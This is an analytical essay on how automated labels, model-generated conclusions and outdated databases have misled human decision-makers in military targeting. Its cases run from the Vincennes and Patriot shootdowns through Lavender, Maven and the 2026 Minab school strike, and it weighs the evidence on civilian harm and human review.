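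A more informative tag, such as "one military code received, not matched to this track", would have shown the doubt. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to keep the transponder device aligned with the selected aircraft. Crowe suggested adding the word "ascending" or "descending". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays. The disaster also led to the TADMUS experiments.

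More than nine hours after the shootdown, a report from the Vincennes still wrongly described an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later pointed out that Crowe's first public account also described the aircraft as diving. Nobody had compared either statement with the tapes when it was made.

Critics have looked beyond the crew's stress. A 1992 thesis hosted by The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents, examines organisational and contextual factors instead. In the same year, Newsweek's "Sea of Lies" accused the Navy of concealing that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters, although the crew had said in radio warnings that the ship was in international waters. If the accusation is true, the inquiry's focus on seven minutes in the control room left out decisions that had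 put the ship in Iranian waters.

### How Patriot software turned aircraft into missiles

On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base, killing both airmen. The false identification came from software, rather than from people as it had on the Vincennes. Patriot combines a radar, computers and interceptor missiles. Its software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and the battery's crew saw the symbol for one coming directly at them. They challenged the track, received no reply and fired.

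The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The software identified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a transponder reply. Its criteria were broad enough to cover many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and as a result a descending Tornado also met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

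The symbol presented a conclusion as an observation. The radar had detected an approaching object, and a rule had found that its path resembled a missile's, but the screen showed "missile" instead of "matches the profile of a missile". Because a fixed rule produced the label, it was a processed output rather than a model-generated conclusion. The investigators could therefore examine the rule's criteria and say what was wrong with them. With a trained classifier, they would have had to test many flight paths to find out which ones it mistook for missiles.

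The crew's check was also less independent than it looked, because the software had already counted the missing transponder reply as a sign of a missile. Another unanswered challenge added little new information. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure of which the airmen had no warning. The battery could challenge aircraft in the encrypted Mode 4 but lacked the codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The board considered the missing codes a contributory factor, although a transponder without power might not have answered in either mode.

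The crew could see little else. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The Register (2004) quotes a description of the troops as "inexperienced", but the Ministry of Defence summary describes the crew as fully trained, though on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on false alarms. US Central Command put more weight on the transponder and reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) that the crew followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Both accounts can be true, since a crew can follow a procedure and still shoot down a friendly aircraft if the procedure requires them to treat the label as fact.

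A Patriot missile also killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, after the system classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

### What the Defense Science Board recommended

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared the two shootdowns with Patriot's record over the whole campaign. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board called the missile defence a substantial success. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With three million observations, an error rate of one in a million would produce three false missile detections on average.

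It found three main shortfalls:

- The Mode 4 identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.
- Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and Aegis ships did not share and match their tracks well enough, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

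The board recommended fixing Mode 4, creating safe return corridors for aircraft, improving the shared picture and giving operators more oversight and control. The last of these would require new software, displays and training.

People already made the decision to fire at the Tornado, but they had little besides the software's label to base it on, so more human control would not have been enough by itself. A display that read "fits broad missile profile; no reply; no link to other radars" would have shown them how weak the evidence was. More time would probably have helped most, because the British inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the crew had about one minute, and waiting could have killed them if the Tornado had been a missile.

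### Layered judgments about Iraq

In October 2002, after weeks of analysis, the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgment for policymakers, which stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein had destroyed the stockpiles in 1991.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) examined whether the underlying reports supported the agencies' assessments. Staff reviewed about 45,000 pages of documents and interviewed more than 200 people. The committee concluded that most of the key judgments were either overstated or unsupported by the raw reporting, and that the agencies had not adequately explained the uncertainties to policymakers (conclusions reproduced by the Acronym Institute).

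One cause was *layering*, in which analysts built assessments on previous judgments "without carrying forward the uncertainties". The committee described this in its fourth conclusion, quoted on OnTheIssues, and said it happened in a few significant instances. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission that reported in 2005, found the same flaw, with one assessment forming the basis for "additional, broader assessments" (also quoted on OnTheIssues).

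The estimate's claims about chemical weapons, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence uses as headings, show how claims can depend on each other. The estimate states without qualification that "Baghdad has chemical weapons". Analysts then assessed that Iraq had begun renewed production of mustard gas and nerve agents. Finally, they judged that Iraq probably had at least 100 tonnes of chemical agents, much of it added in the last year, though they admitted having "little specific information" about the stockpile. The claim about recent additions makes sense only if Iraq had resumed production or obtained the agents elsewhere. A reader who took resumed production as fact would therefore find the 100-tonne figure more credible than it was.

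The estimate also judged that Iraq's small drones were "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents". That judgement rested largely on Iraq's past programmes and on what such aircraft could do. Most analysts discounted reports that Iraq was seeking reconnaissance equipment for the drones. A single stream of reporting described an Iraqi agent trying to buy mapping software that covered the United States. The estimate treated this as strongly suggesting that Iraq was looking into attacks on American territory.

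Analysts inferred the target and the biological cargo from an observed attempt to buy software. Another intelligence document warned that Iraq would probably describe the drones as target drones or reconnaissance aircraft. Analysts who expected this answer whether or not it was true could learn little from it, yet they were quick to treat such explanations as a cover story.

The error is harder to trace to a single moment here than on the Vincennes. It occurred each time an analyst used an earlier assessment as a premise without its doubts. A 1993 estimate had openly listed the assumption that Saddam Hussein would not fully comply with UN resolutions. Later analysts did not seriously consider that he might have destroyed his weapons, so they in effect treated the assumption as a fact. They also had few new observations that might have challenged it. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’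 Condemned* quotes the committee's finding that the CIA had no human source collecting intelligence on these weapons inside Iraq after UN inspectors left in 1998.

Under ICD 203, the later rule on separating information from judgment, analysts should mark "Iraq has resumed production" as a judgment. That addresses the problem within one report, but layering happens between reports, when one report cites another's judgment as its source. Each later report therefore has to repeat the label and the probability along with the claim, or readers cannot see the uncertainty in the chain of inferences.

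Such a label might have lowered confidence without reversing the conclusion. Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to believe that Iraq still had such weapons, and even a careful analyst could have judged that it probably did. More time would have helped only if analysts had used it to go back to the original reports, because some assumptions were already a decade old. Placing each key judgment beside its supporting reports would have shown how few there were.

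### Stanislav Petrov's doubt

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov faced a similar problem and kept the computer's conclusion separate from the evidence. He was on duty at the Soviet command centre for satellites used to detect American missile launches. The system reported one launch, then four more, and rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". After a few minutes, Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

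Petrov later said in interviews that he made the decision because an American first strike would probably involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, and because he did not fully trust the new system. He also looked for independent confirmation, but specialists who watched for launches by eye had seen no launches, and no ground radar had reported a missile. The lack of radar reports was weak evidence at that stage, because missiles launched from the United States would not yet have risen above the radars' horizon. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellite system had wrongly identified as rocket exhaust.

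The software inferred a "launch" from points of light, and "highest" was its confidence in that inference. The four further alerts came from the same warning system, so they did not independently confirm the first. A display showing the source of each alert would have made this clear to a less experienced officer. Petrov had slightly more time than the Patriot crew, and his task was to assess the warning, not to fire.

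He also admitted that he had been unsure, putting the odds at about even. If the missiles had been real, his report would have deprived the Soviet leadership of some of the few minutes it had to respond. The attack on the USS Stark shows the danger of waiting. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate with missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The US Navy then gave its captains clearer authority to defend their ships, and Rogers had the attack in mind when he fired at Flight 655.

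The account of Petrov's decision rests largely on the memories of those involved, and there is no public record of it as detailed as the tapes from the Vincennes. Even with those tapes, analysts could not recover what Rogers and his main air-warfare adviser had done at their consoles.

Governments open inquiries mostly when somebody was wrong, so they rarely examine correct judgements like the one Petrov is remembered for. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes ignored clues look more obvious than they were. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence tried to limit this effect by having its staff disregard post-war discoveries, as far as possible, until they had analysed the pre-war material. It also warned that meticulous analysis can be completely wrong and careless analysis completely right. To learn how often a label misleads a crew, investigators would also need recordings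 from days when the crew believed the label and nothing went wrong.

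## Targeting systems observed in use

Outsiders have no such recordings for the AI targeting systems now in service, only officials' statements to legislators, accounts from a few soldiers who spoke to journalists, and counts of strikes and deaths. These sources cover the systems' inputs and speed fairly well but contain little about what the officer who approves a strike sees on the screen.

### Maven Smart System

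Project Maven began in 2017 with the narrow task of helping intelligence analysts search drone video. Analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching it for small anomalies, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer wrote in a May statement to a House subcommittee (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Engineers trained models to go through the video and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. At that stage the analyst still looked at the video, so a model's conclusion served to direct the analyst to the sensor data.

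The present system has two main parts. One is a set of image models. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, they detect, identify and characterise objects in imagery and video, and the agency feeds these detections into several other platforms. The other is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) describes as a single visualisation tool for feeds from drones, radar, satellites and text. Stanley adds new sources of intercepted signals. Observations, processed outputs and model conclusions therefore all enter the same platform.

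Maven has more than 50,000 users, from operators in the field to the president. In Europe, US forces are adapting it to replace their older common operational picture. Once Maven replaces it, a model's label can reach the shared picture without a separate connection.

The steps between a detection and a strike are only partly public. In the war with Iran, AI tools synthesised intelligence, helped to prioritise targets and built strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in that war, as promising that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Cooper's promise does not cover whether those humans see the observation itself or only its label. Stanley does not describe who approves a target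 at which stage, or whether that person can open the video frames behind a detection.

In some arrangements, the image may not reach the headquarters. Project Ploughshares' *The AI-enhanced kill chain* cites an account in The Economist of Scarlet Dragon, a US exercise series in which soldiers helped develop Maven. Instead of high-definition images for people, satellites sent estimates of a target's position in a compact form that another sensor or a targeting system could read. This saves time and bandwidth. But an officer who clicked on such an estimate might find only coordinates, unless the message also carried the image's identifier and somebody had kept the original image.

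Officials publish several figures on targeting speed. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) cites a report that processing satellite imagery for strike recommendations once took 12 hours and now takes less than a minute. Stanley writes that Maven and a related data platform cut targeting timelines in the Iran war "from days into seconds", and that synchronising targeting across the region now takes hours instead of weeks. The figures describe different tasks, and none shows how long a person spends looking at the evidence.

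Figures on accuracy are much scarcer. NGA counts among Maven's successes that it has improved its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but gives no error rates. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), citing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. Those models are years old, and the figures are hard to interpret because "detection accuracy" could mean the share of real vehicles that a model found or the share of its alerts that were right.

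### One detection at Barisha

The fullest public account of a single Maven detection concerns the October 2019 raid by US special forces on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance covered the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi links this detection to a vehicle carrying three labourers home from an olive press. Two of them died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

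If Shabibi has matched the right vehicle, the model correctly detected a vehicle on the road. The claim that the vehicle was a threat needed separate evidence, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether a model, an analyst or the commander made it. A detector can meet any accuracy target for finding vehicles and still direct a helicopter to the wrong people. Accurate detection may even make this error more likely, because without the alert nobody would have considered the vehicle.

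### Lavender and Gospel

The Israeli military has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to propose targets in Gaza. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a Danish study, describes Gospel as combining data from drones, satellites and other sensors for rapid targeting decisions. Lavender analyses patterns of behaviour to help identify combatants. In press accounts, Gospel mainly proposes buildings and Lavender proposes people.

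The detailed claims about Lavender come from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that at one point it had marked about 37,000 people. Early in the war, staff checked several hundred of the marked people by hand and found that about 90% had been marked correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence or why Lavender had marked each person. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

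Checking that a target is a man adds very little information. Suppose all the militants on the list are men, and so are nine in ten of the people Lavender marked by mistake. The check then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. It raises the odds that the target is a militant from 9:1 to 10:1, and the probability from 90% to 91%. An officer who performs the check thousands of times could reasonably feel that a person has reviewed every case, but almost all the confidence that a target is a militant still comes from the model.

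An error rate of 10% across the whole list would mean about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. The real number could be higher or lower, because a sample of several hundred estimates the rate only to within about three percentage points, and only for the score threshold in use when staff drew the sample. An officer told +972 that they attacked at a lower threshold on days with too few targets. The people this added would probably have included a larger share of mistakes.

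The Israeli military disputed the account, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

The military and the officers disagree about what kind of information Lavender provides. The military describes it as a processed output that brings together existing records, while the officers describe it as a model-generated conclusion. The same software could supply both, and an officer looking at a name on a list might not know which had put it there. The two sides also disagree about how analysts check the names, although a directive describes what analysts must do and the officers were describing what they did. Logs of which intelligence files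 each analyst opened, and for how long, would do much to settle how the names were checked.

The military said on its website in 2023 that the goal for Gospel was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A match is reassuring only if the person reaches a conclusion before seeing the recommendation, as participants in the aircraft experiments did.

By their own account, officers using Lavender could have examined raw intelligence, but the procedure did not require it. An officer may be unable to explain why a model gave someone a score of 85 and still be able to establish from intercepted calls whether that person is a militant. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft argues that such systems make the basis of a targeting decision "by design unknowable" to the commanders who authorise it, but in Lavender's case this puts too much of the blame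 on the technology.

Correct recommendations can also lead to more deaths. In an essay, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers how targeting systems affect human judgment and how they let armed forces generate lawful targets faster and in greater numbers. If each lawful strike carries some risk to bystanders, ten times as many strikes may kill roughly ten times as many bystanders, even if every target is labelled correctly.

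### Vezha, Avengers and an invented captain

Matei and Reed open their article, published by the US Army War College, with a Ukrainian intelligence officer, Captain Mykola Shevchenko, east of Bakhmut. His display shows only enemy markers with threat levels and confidence scores, because Ukraine's Vezha and Avengers software has already processed the drone footage. He receives an alert that a suspected armoured column has halted three kilometres to the north. Heat signatures confirm soldiers on foot, and the AI suggests an artillery staging point based on "logistical patterns". Shevchenko requests a strike without needing the full feeds or reports, and the strike follows moments later.

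This scenario is fictional and illustrative, according to the first endnote, so it is not evidence of what Ukrainian officers see or how they approve strikes. A reader who skips the endnotes could easily cite it as a combat report.

Matei and Reed also describe two real tools in Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system. Avengers detects enemy equipment in thousands of simultaneous video streams, and Vezha processes drone footage for analysts to identify and classify objects. Vezha's analysts therefore work with the footage itself, which the fictional captain never opens. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* reports that Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, confirmed in March 2026 that Delta's targeting models are trained on real battlefield data. This should help the models recognise new Russian vehicles and camouflage, but an unverified label could also become training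 data a month later.

Matei and Reed argue that detailed data should flow up to headquarters and short, selected guidance should flow down. They cite research in which extra information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. A captain near the front has a poor connection and little time, and large staffs make headquarters easier to find and hit. These are all reasons to keep the display simple.

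In the scene, the person with the least information requests the strike. The heat signatures are observations, "armoured column" is at least partly a label, and the staging point is an inference from both. The alert combines them, and the analysts who could separate them are still working through the data when the ravine explodes. A headquarters that held the footage could confirm the identification before approving the request. This would keep the captain's display uncluttered but add some delay.

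Matei and Reed also describe a French concept that separates data from conclusions more clearly. Fixed rules raise alerts about simple facts, such as damage to a bridge, while people and machines together assess harder matters, such as a change in the enemy's posture. Commanders review the evidence and the recommended courses of action on one dashboard. The article's proposed measure of trust, how often commanders adopt recommendations, is less helpful because it rises both when a system improves and when people stop checking its output.

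### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, and The Intercept published an attempt to measure Maven's effect from outside. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compares the two years before and after December 2017, when Maven's models arrived at Baledogle airbase in Somalia. Engineers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. The data are strikes that Airwars attributes to US forces and the lowest documented number of civilian deaths, as Bot Mutiny summarises them:

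| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike, but that part of the change is less certain. One in seven of the 64 earlier strikes is about 9, and one in five of the 153 later strikes is about 31. If the risk per strike had not changed, a difference at least that large would occur by chance roughly a quarter of the time.

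One would expect more strikes from a system built to find more targets faster, but also from looser rules. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Shabibi names all these factors and writes that establishing AI's role from a large enough sample of cases is "nigh impossible".

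The dates also complicate the comparison. The Intercept (2020) reports that the rules were loosened in March 2017, so about nine of the 24 months "before Maven" already fell under the new rules. A month-by-month count would help. If strikes and deaths jumped in the spring of 2017, the new rules are the more likely cause, while a second jump after December would suggest that Maven, or something else that began that winter, was responsible. But with only 25 deaths in the earlier period, a few especially deadly strikes could create or hide such a pattern.

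Shabibi also concludes that no evidence supports advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is correct, but a benefit would have been hard to detect in the same data. If Maven had prevented some mistakes while the new rules more than doubled the number of strikes, deaths would still have risen.

The death counts depend on which reports a researcher accepts. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91–167 civilian deaths since 2007 from incidents that US forces confirmed or that Airwars rated as fairly well supported. The minimums in the new analysis add up to 104 for four years, more than Airwars' minimum for the whole campaign, so the analysis probably includes weaker reports. The US military had confirmed five civilian deaths since 2007.

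Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Bot Mutiny found no Pentagon response in the article. A similar study of current operations would have even less official data. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

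Individual cases may reveal more than totals. On 1 April 2018, a few months after Maven arrived, a US strike near El Buur killed a woman and a child. The Intercept (2023) published the Pentagon's investigation, which acknowledged both deaths. The Americans watching had mistaken the woman and child for one man. U.S. Africa Command has since opened a new investigation after civil society organisations supplied further information. The published accounts do not mention Maven. An investigator with the mission's records could check whether the video carried a machine-generated label and, if so, whether it affected what the crew believed they saw.

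### Can approval keep up with verification?

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses argued human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The five witnesses listed in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts, and none represented the Pentagon or a manufacturer.

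Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they test and validate it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) considers the incomplete or outdated data around the models as well as their error rates. The strike on the school in Minab made this data problem widely known. A fast system can deliver an old database entry to the person approving a strike before anyone has checked its age.

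Still, the volume of targets does not by itself make checking impossible. US forces were striking Iran on 28 February 2026, and by 13 April they had hit more than 13,000 targets, or about one every five minutes. Checking each target for ten minutes would have kept two analysts busy around the clock, and checking each for an hour would have taken about twelve. A large military can provide that many people, especially since staffs can prepare many fixed targets in advance. The real rate was surely uneven, and checks are hardest for mobile targets during the busiest hours. The hearing's warning therefore applies most clearly where a procedure allows approval before the check is finished.

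Stanley's statement gives much of the military's case, that tired analysts moved between eight disconnected screens before Maven and that the models can now sift large datasets faster and often more accurately than any analyst alone. Matei and Reed likewise write that automating the flow of data reduces errors. The inquiry into the Patriot shootdowns lends the argument some support, since the batteries lacked a shared picture that might have revealed a friendly aircraft. On the farm road, combining data quickly could bring up a police report of a stolen milk tanker in time to stop the strike. If the vehicle is a launcher, the same speed could save the soldiers it is about to fire at.

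Stanley gives numbers for speed, users and targets, but none for errors found or lives saved. The Pentagon could test its case by comparing the number of targets staff withdrew because Maven showed them contradictory information with the number of wrong targets Maven proposed.

### What remains behind classification

The number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that relied on Maven's algorithms is classified, according to Shabibi. For some strikes, there may be no record of AI use to declassify. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that when the Pentagon faced questions about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, it replied that it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. If that reply is accurate, even the military's own investigators could not trace those targets back to a model's label.

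Casualty counts cannot show how often a system mislabels targets. They include civilians who died near a correctly identified target, and they omit wrong targets that staff caught in time and strikes that destroyed an empty building. The six former officers who spoke to +972 described what they and their colleagues did, but six accounts are too few to show how typical their unit was.

The screens are equally hard for outsiders to judge. A demonstration may show that each label links to its source image, but not how many officers follow that link on a night shift. An armed force could publish the share of approved targets for which someone opened the underlying observation before approval, and the share of targets that staff rejected after opening it, without revealing any targets or details of the algorithm.

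## The Minab school strike and the false report on a Chinese ship

In two cases from the 2026 war with Iran, reporters have reconstructed part of what American staffs checked before they acted. On 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab. A US target database reportedly still listed the building as a site of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. That spring, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report in which a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. US officials have confirmed little about Minab and nothing about the ship, so most public knowledge of the staff work in both cases comes from anonymous sources.

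### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school was a two-storey building beside an IRGC naval compound. Airwars (2026) compiled dozens of accounts of the attack. Teachers had just begun sending the children home because of the war, and many parents were still on their way. Witnesses put the first explosion between 11:16 and 11:20 a.m. At least two missiles hit the school.

Physical evidence suggests that the United States carried out the strike. Munitions experts identified fragments photographed at the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile. The investigative group Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring compound, and noted that no other country in the war is known to have these missiles. Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report*, an article for the news site Antiwar.com, that President Trump at first blamed Iran without providing evidence. Human Rights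 Watch (2026) found signs of highly accurate guided weapons rather than missiles that had gone astray. The missiles therefore probably hit the building planners had chosen, and the mistake was in choosing it.

The death toll changed as forensic staff identified the bodies, some of them only by DNA:

| Source | Dead | Children among the dead |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, early March | 168 | At least 110 |
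| Minab's prosecutor, 9 April | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars, October | 157–168 | 123–125 |

Amnesty International (2026) relays the early official figures, which contain an error. The judiciary's news agency announced at least 110 dead schoolchildren, but its breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120. The prosecutor also counted 120 schoolchildren, 73 boys and 47 girls, and included an unborn child in the total of 156 dead. Airwars named all 157 people in its minimum death toll. A UN fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

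### From database entry to strike list

The database entry had once been correct. Satellite images reviewed by the broadcaster NPR show that the school building used to be part of the base, and that a wall went up between the two some time between 2013 and 2016. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) described the findings of a preliminary military inquiry, citing people briefed on it. According to them, officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, had created the strike coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) provided. No official has confirmed this publicly.

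The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a later Los Angeles Times investigation into how the entry had lasted so long. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

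The entry and the analyst's note were both processed outputs, and they contradicted each other. Target planners could see only the older one. When Bloomberg asked about these flaws, the DIA did not address them directly, and a spokesperson said its analysts' work was thorough.

The DIA's priorities may also have contributed. The New York Times reports that the agency had focused on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea, and that Iran's navy had not been a top priority. An agency with limited staff can't keep every entry up to date, and a naval compound in a provincial town would be an obvious one to neglect. Trump then made the Iranian navy one of the war's main targets, so planners needed entries that had mattered little for years.

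The imagery behind the target was seven years old, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder cites. That dates it to about 2019, when the wall had stood for at least three years. Reuters found the school's coloured walls in satellite images from as early as 2018. If these dates are right, the old imagery already showed evidence that the building no longer belonged to the base, which fits the analyst's note from the same year. In that case, the interpretation was more out of date than the imagery, and a new image would have helped only if somebody had also asked what the building was for.

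A recent picture would have made that question easier to answer, because images from the months before the war show playground markings. The school also had a public website with photographs of girls in pink and white uniforms, and a local online business directory listed it. Three days after the strike, Al Jazeera reported from satellite images and other public material that the school had been separate from the military site for at least ten years. Its journalists had the advantage of knowing which building to examine, but planners also had a location for every target on their list.

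Planners could not have learned from satellite images whether children were in the building that morning. Live drone video might have shown them, since a teacher was in the schoolyard with preschool children when the first missile hit. But forces usually plan cruise-missile strikes on fixed targets in advance, and on the first day of a war they may not have a drone to spare for each target.

American doctrine provides a further, optional check called *target vetting*, in which staff test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Even vetting could have failed here, because anyone who compared the target only with the official database would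 have found a match.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the same newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.

### The dispute over Maven's part

Investigators considered early on whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused the mistake, The New York Times reported in March. Published accounts of what the software did are hard to reconcile:

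- According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target.
- The Decoder writes that Claude, the language model that Anthropic supplied for Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.
- According to The New York Times, Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.
- Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not independently select or remove targets, and that commanders decide on strikes.
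- David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said on 23 October that AI had helped with targeting but that a human had, in Petraeus's belief, made the final decision.

Some of the disagreement may be about words, since people may use "suggested target" and "point of interest" for the same thing. Software can also recommend a site that a commander then approves, so Bloomberg's report and the Pentagon's statement can both be true. Petraeus left government long before the war and was giving an opinion. Even if it is correct, it does not establish what that person saw of the building.

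The word "recommended" also leaves unclear where Maven got the site. It may have taken the building from the database and ranked it among other targets. The recommendation would then have been a model-generated conclusion based on an outdated processed output, and would have added no evidence about the building's use. An officer who saw both the database entry and the recommendation could still have treated them as two separate reasons to strike.

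Alternatively, a model may have misread newer images or messages as signs of military activity, an error that updating the database might not have prevented. The reports about old DIA data make the first explanation more likely, but only the military's records could rule out the second.

In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Outdated target data caused similar mistakes before such systems existed. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials relied on maps and databases that did not show its current location. If Maven made a difference at Minab, it may have been by speeding up targeting, because staff who receive a thousand suggestions in a day have less time to question each one.

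### What officials have admitted

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a House committee on 30 April that the strike was still under investigation. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told the committee that staff had examined 39 incidents from a New York Times article and that only one "correlated with a US strike". According to Airwars' transcript, Cooper described that incident as a strike on "the girl's school that is an active IRGC base". Taken literally, this description repeated the database's mistake 80 days after the strike, though Cooper may have meant that the school stood next to an active base.

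Cooper did not accept responsibility on behalf of the United States. In the same testimony, Cooper said that a more comprehensive investigation, led by an outside organisation, was close to finishing. In July a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry by 23 October.

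The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran released its report on 14 September. On Minab, it found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That standard of proof is lower than the one a criminal court would apply. The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity during its crackdown on protests, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a reprint from the UN's news service.

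Anzalone writes that the mission found the building was targeted intentionally. The quoted passages support the narrower reading that American forces meant to hit this building but had not properly checked what it was. The mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and described the mental element as recklessness. On that view, an outdated database explains the strike but does not excuse it, because the attackers had a duty to verify the target.

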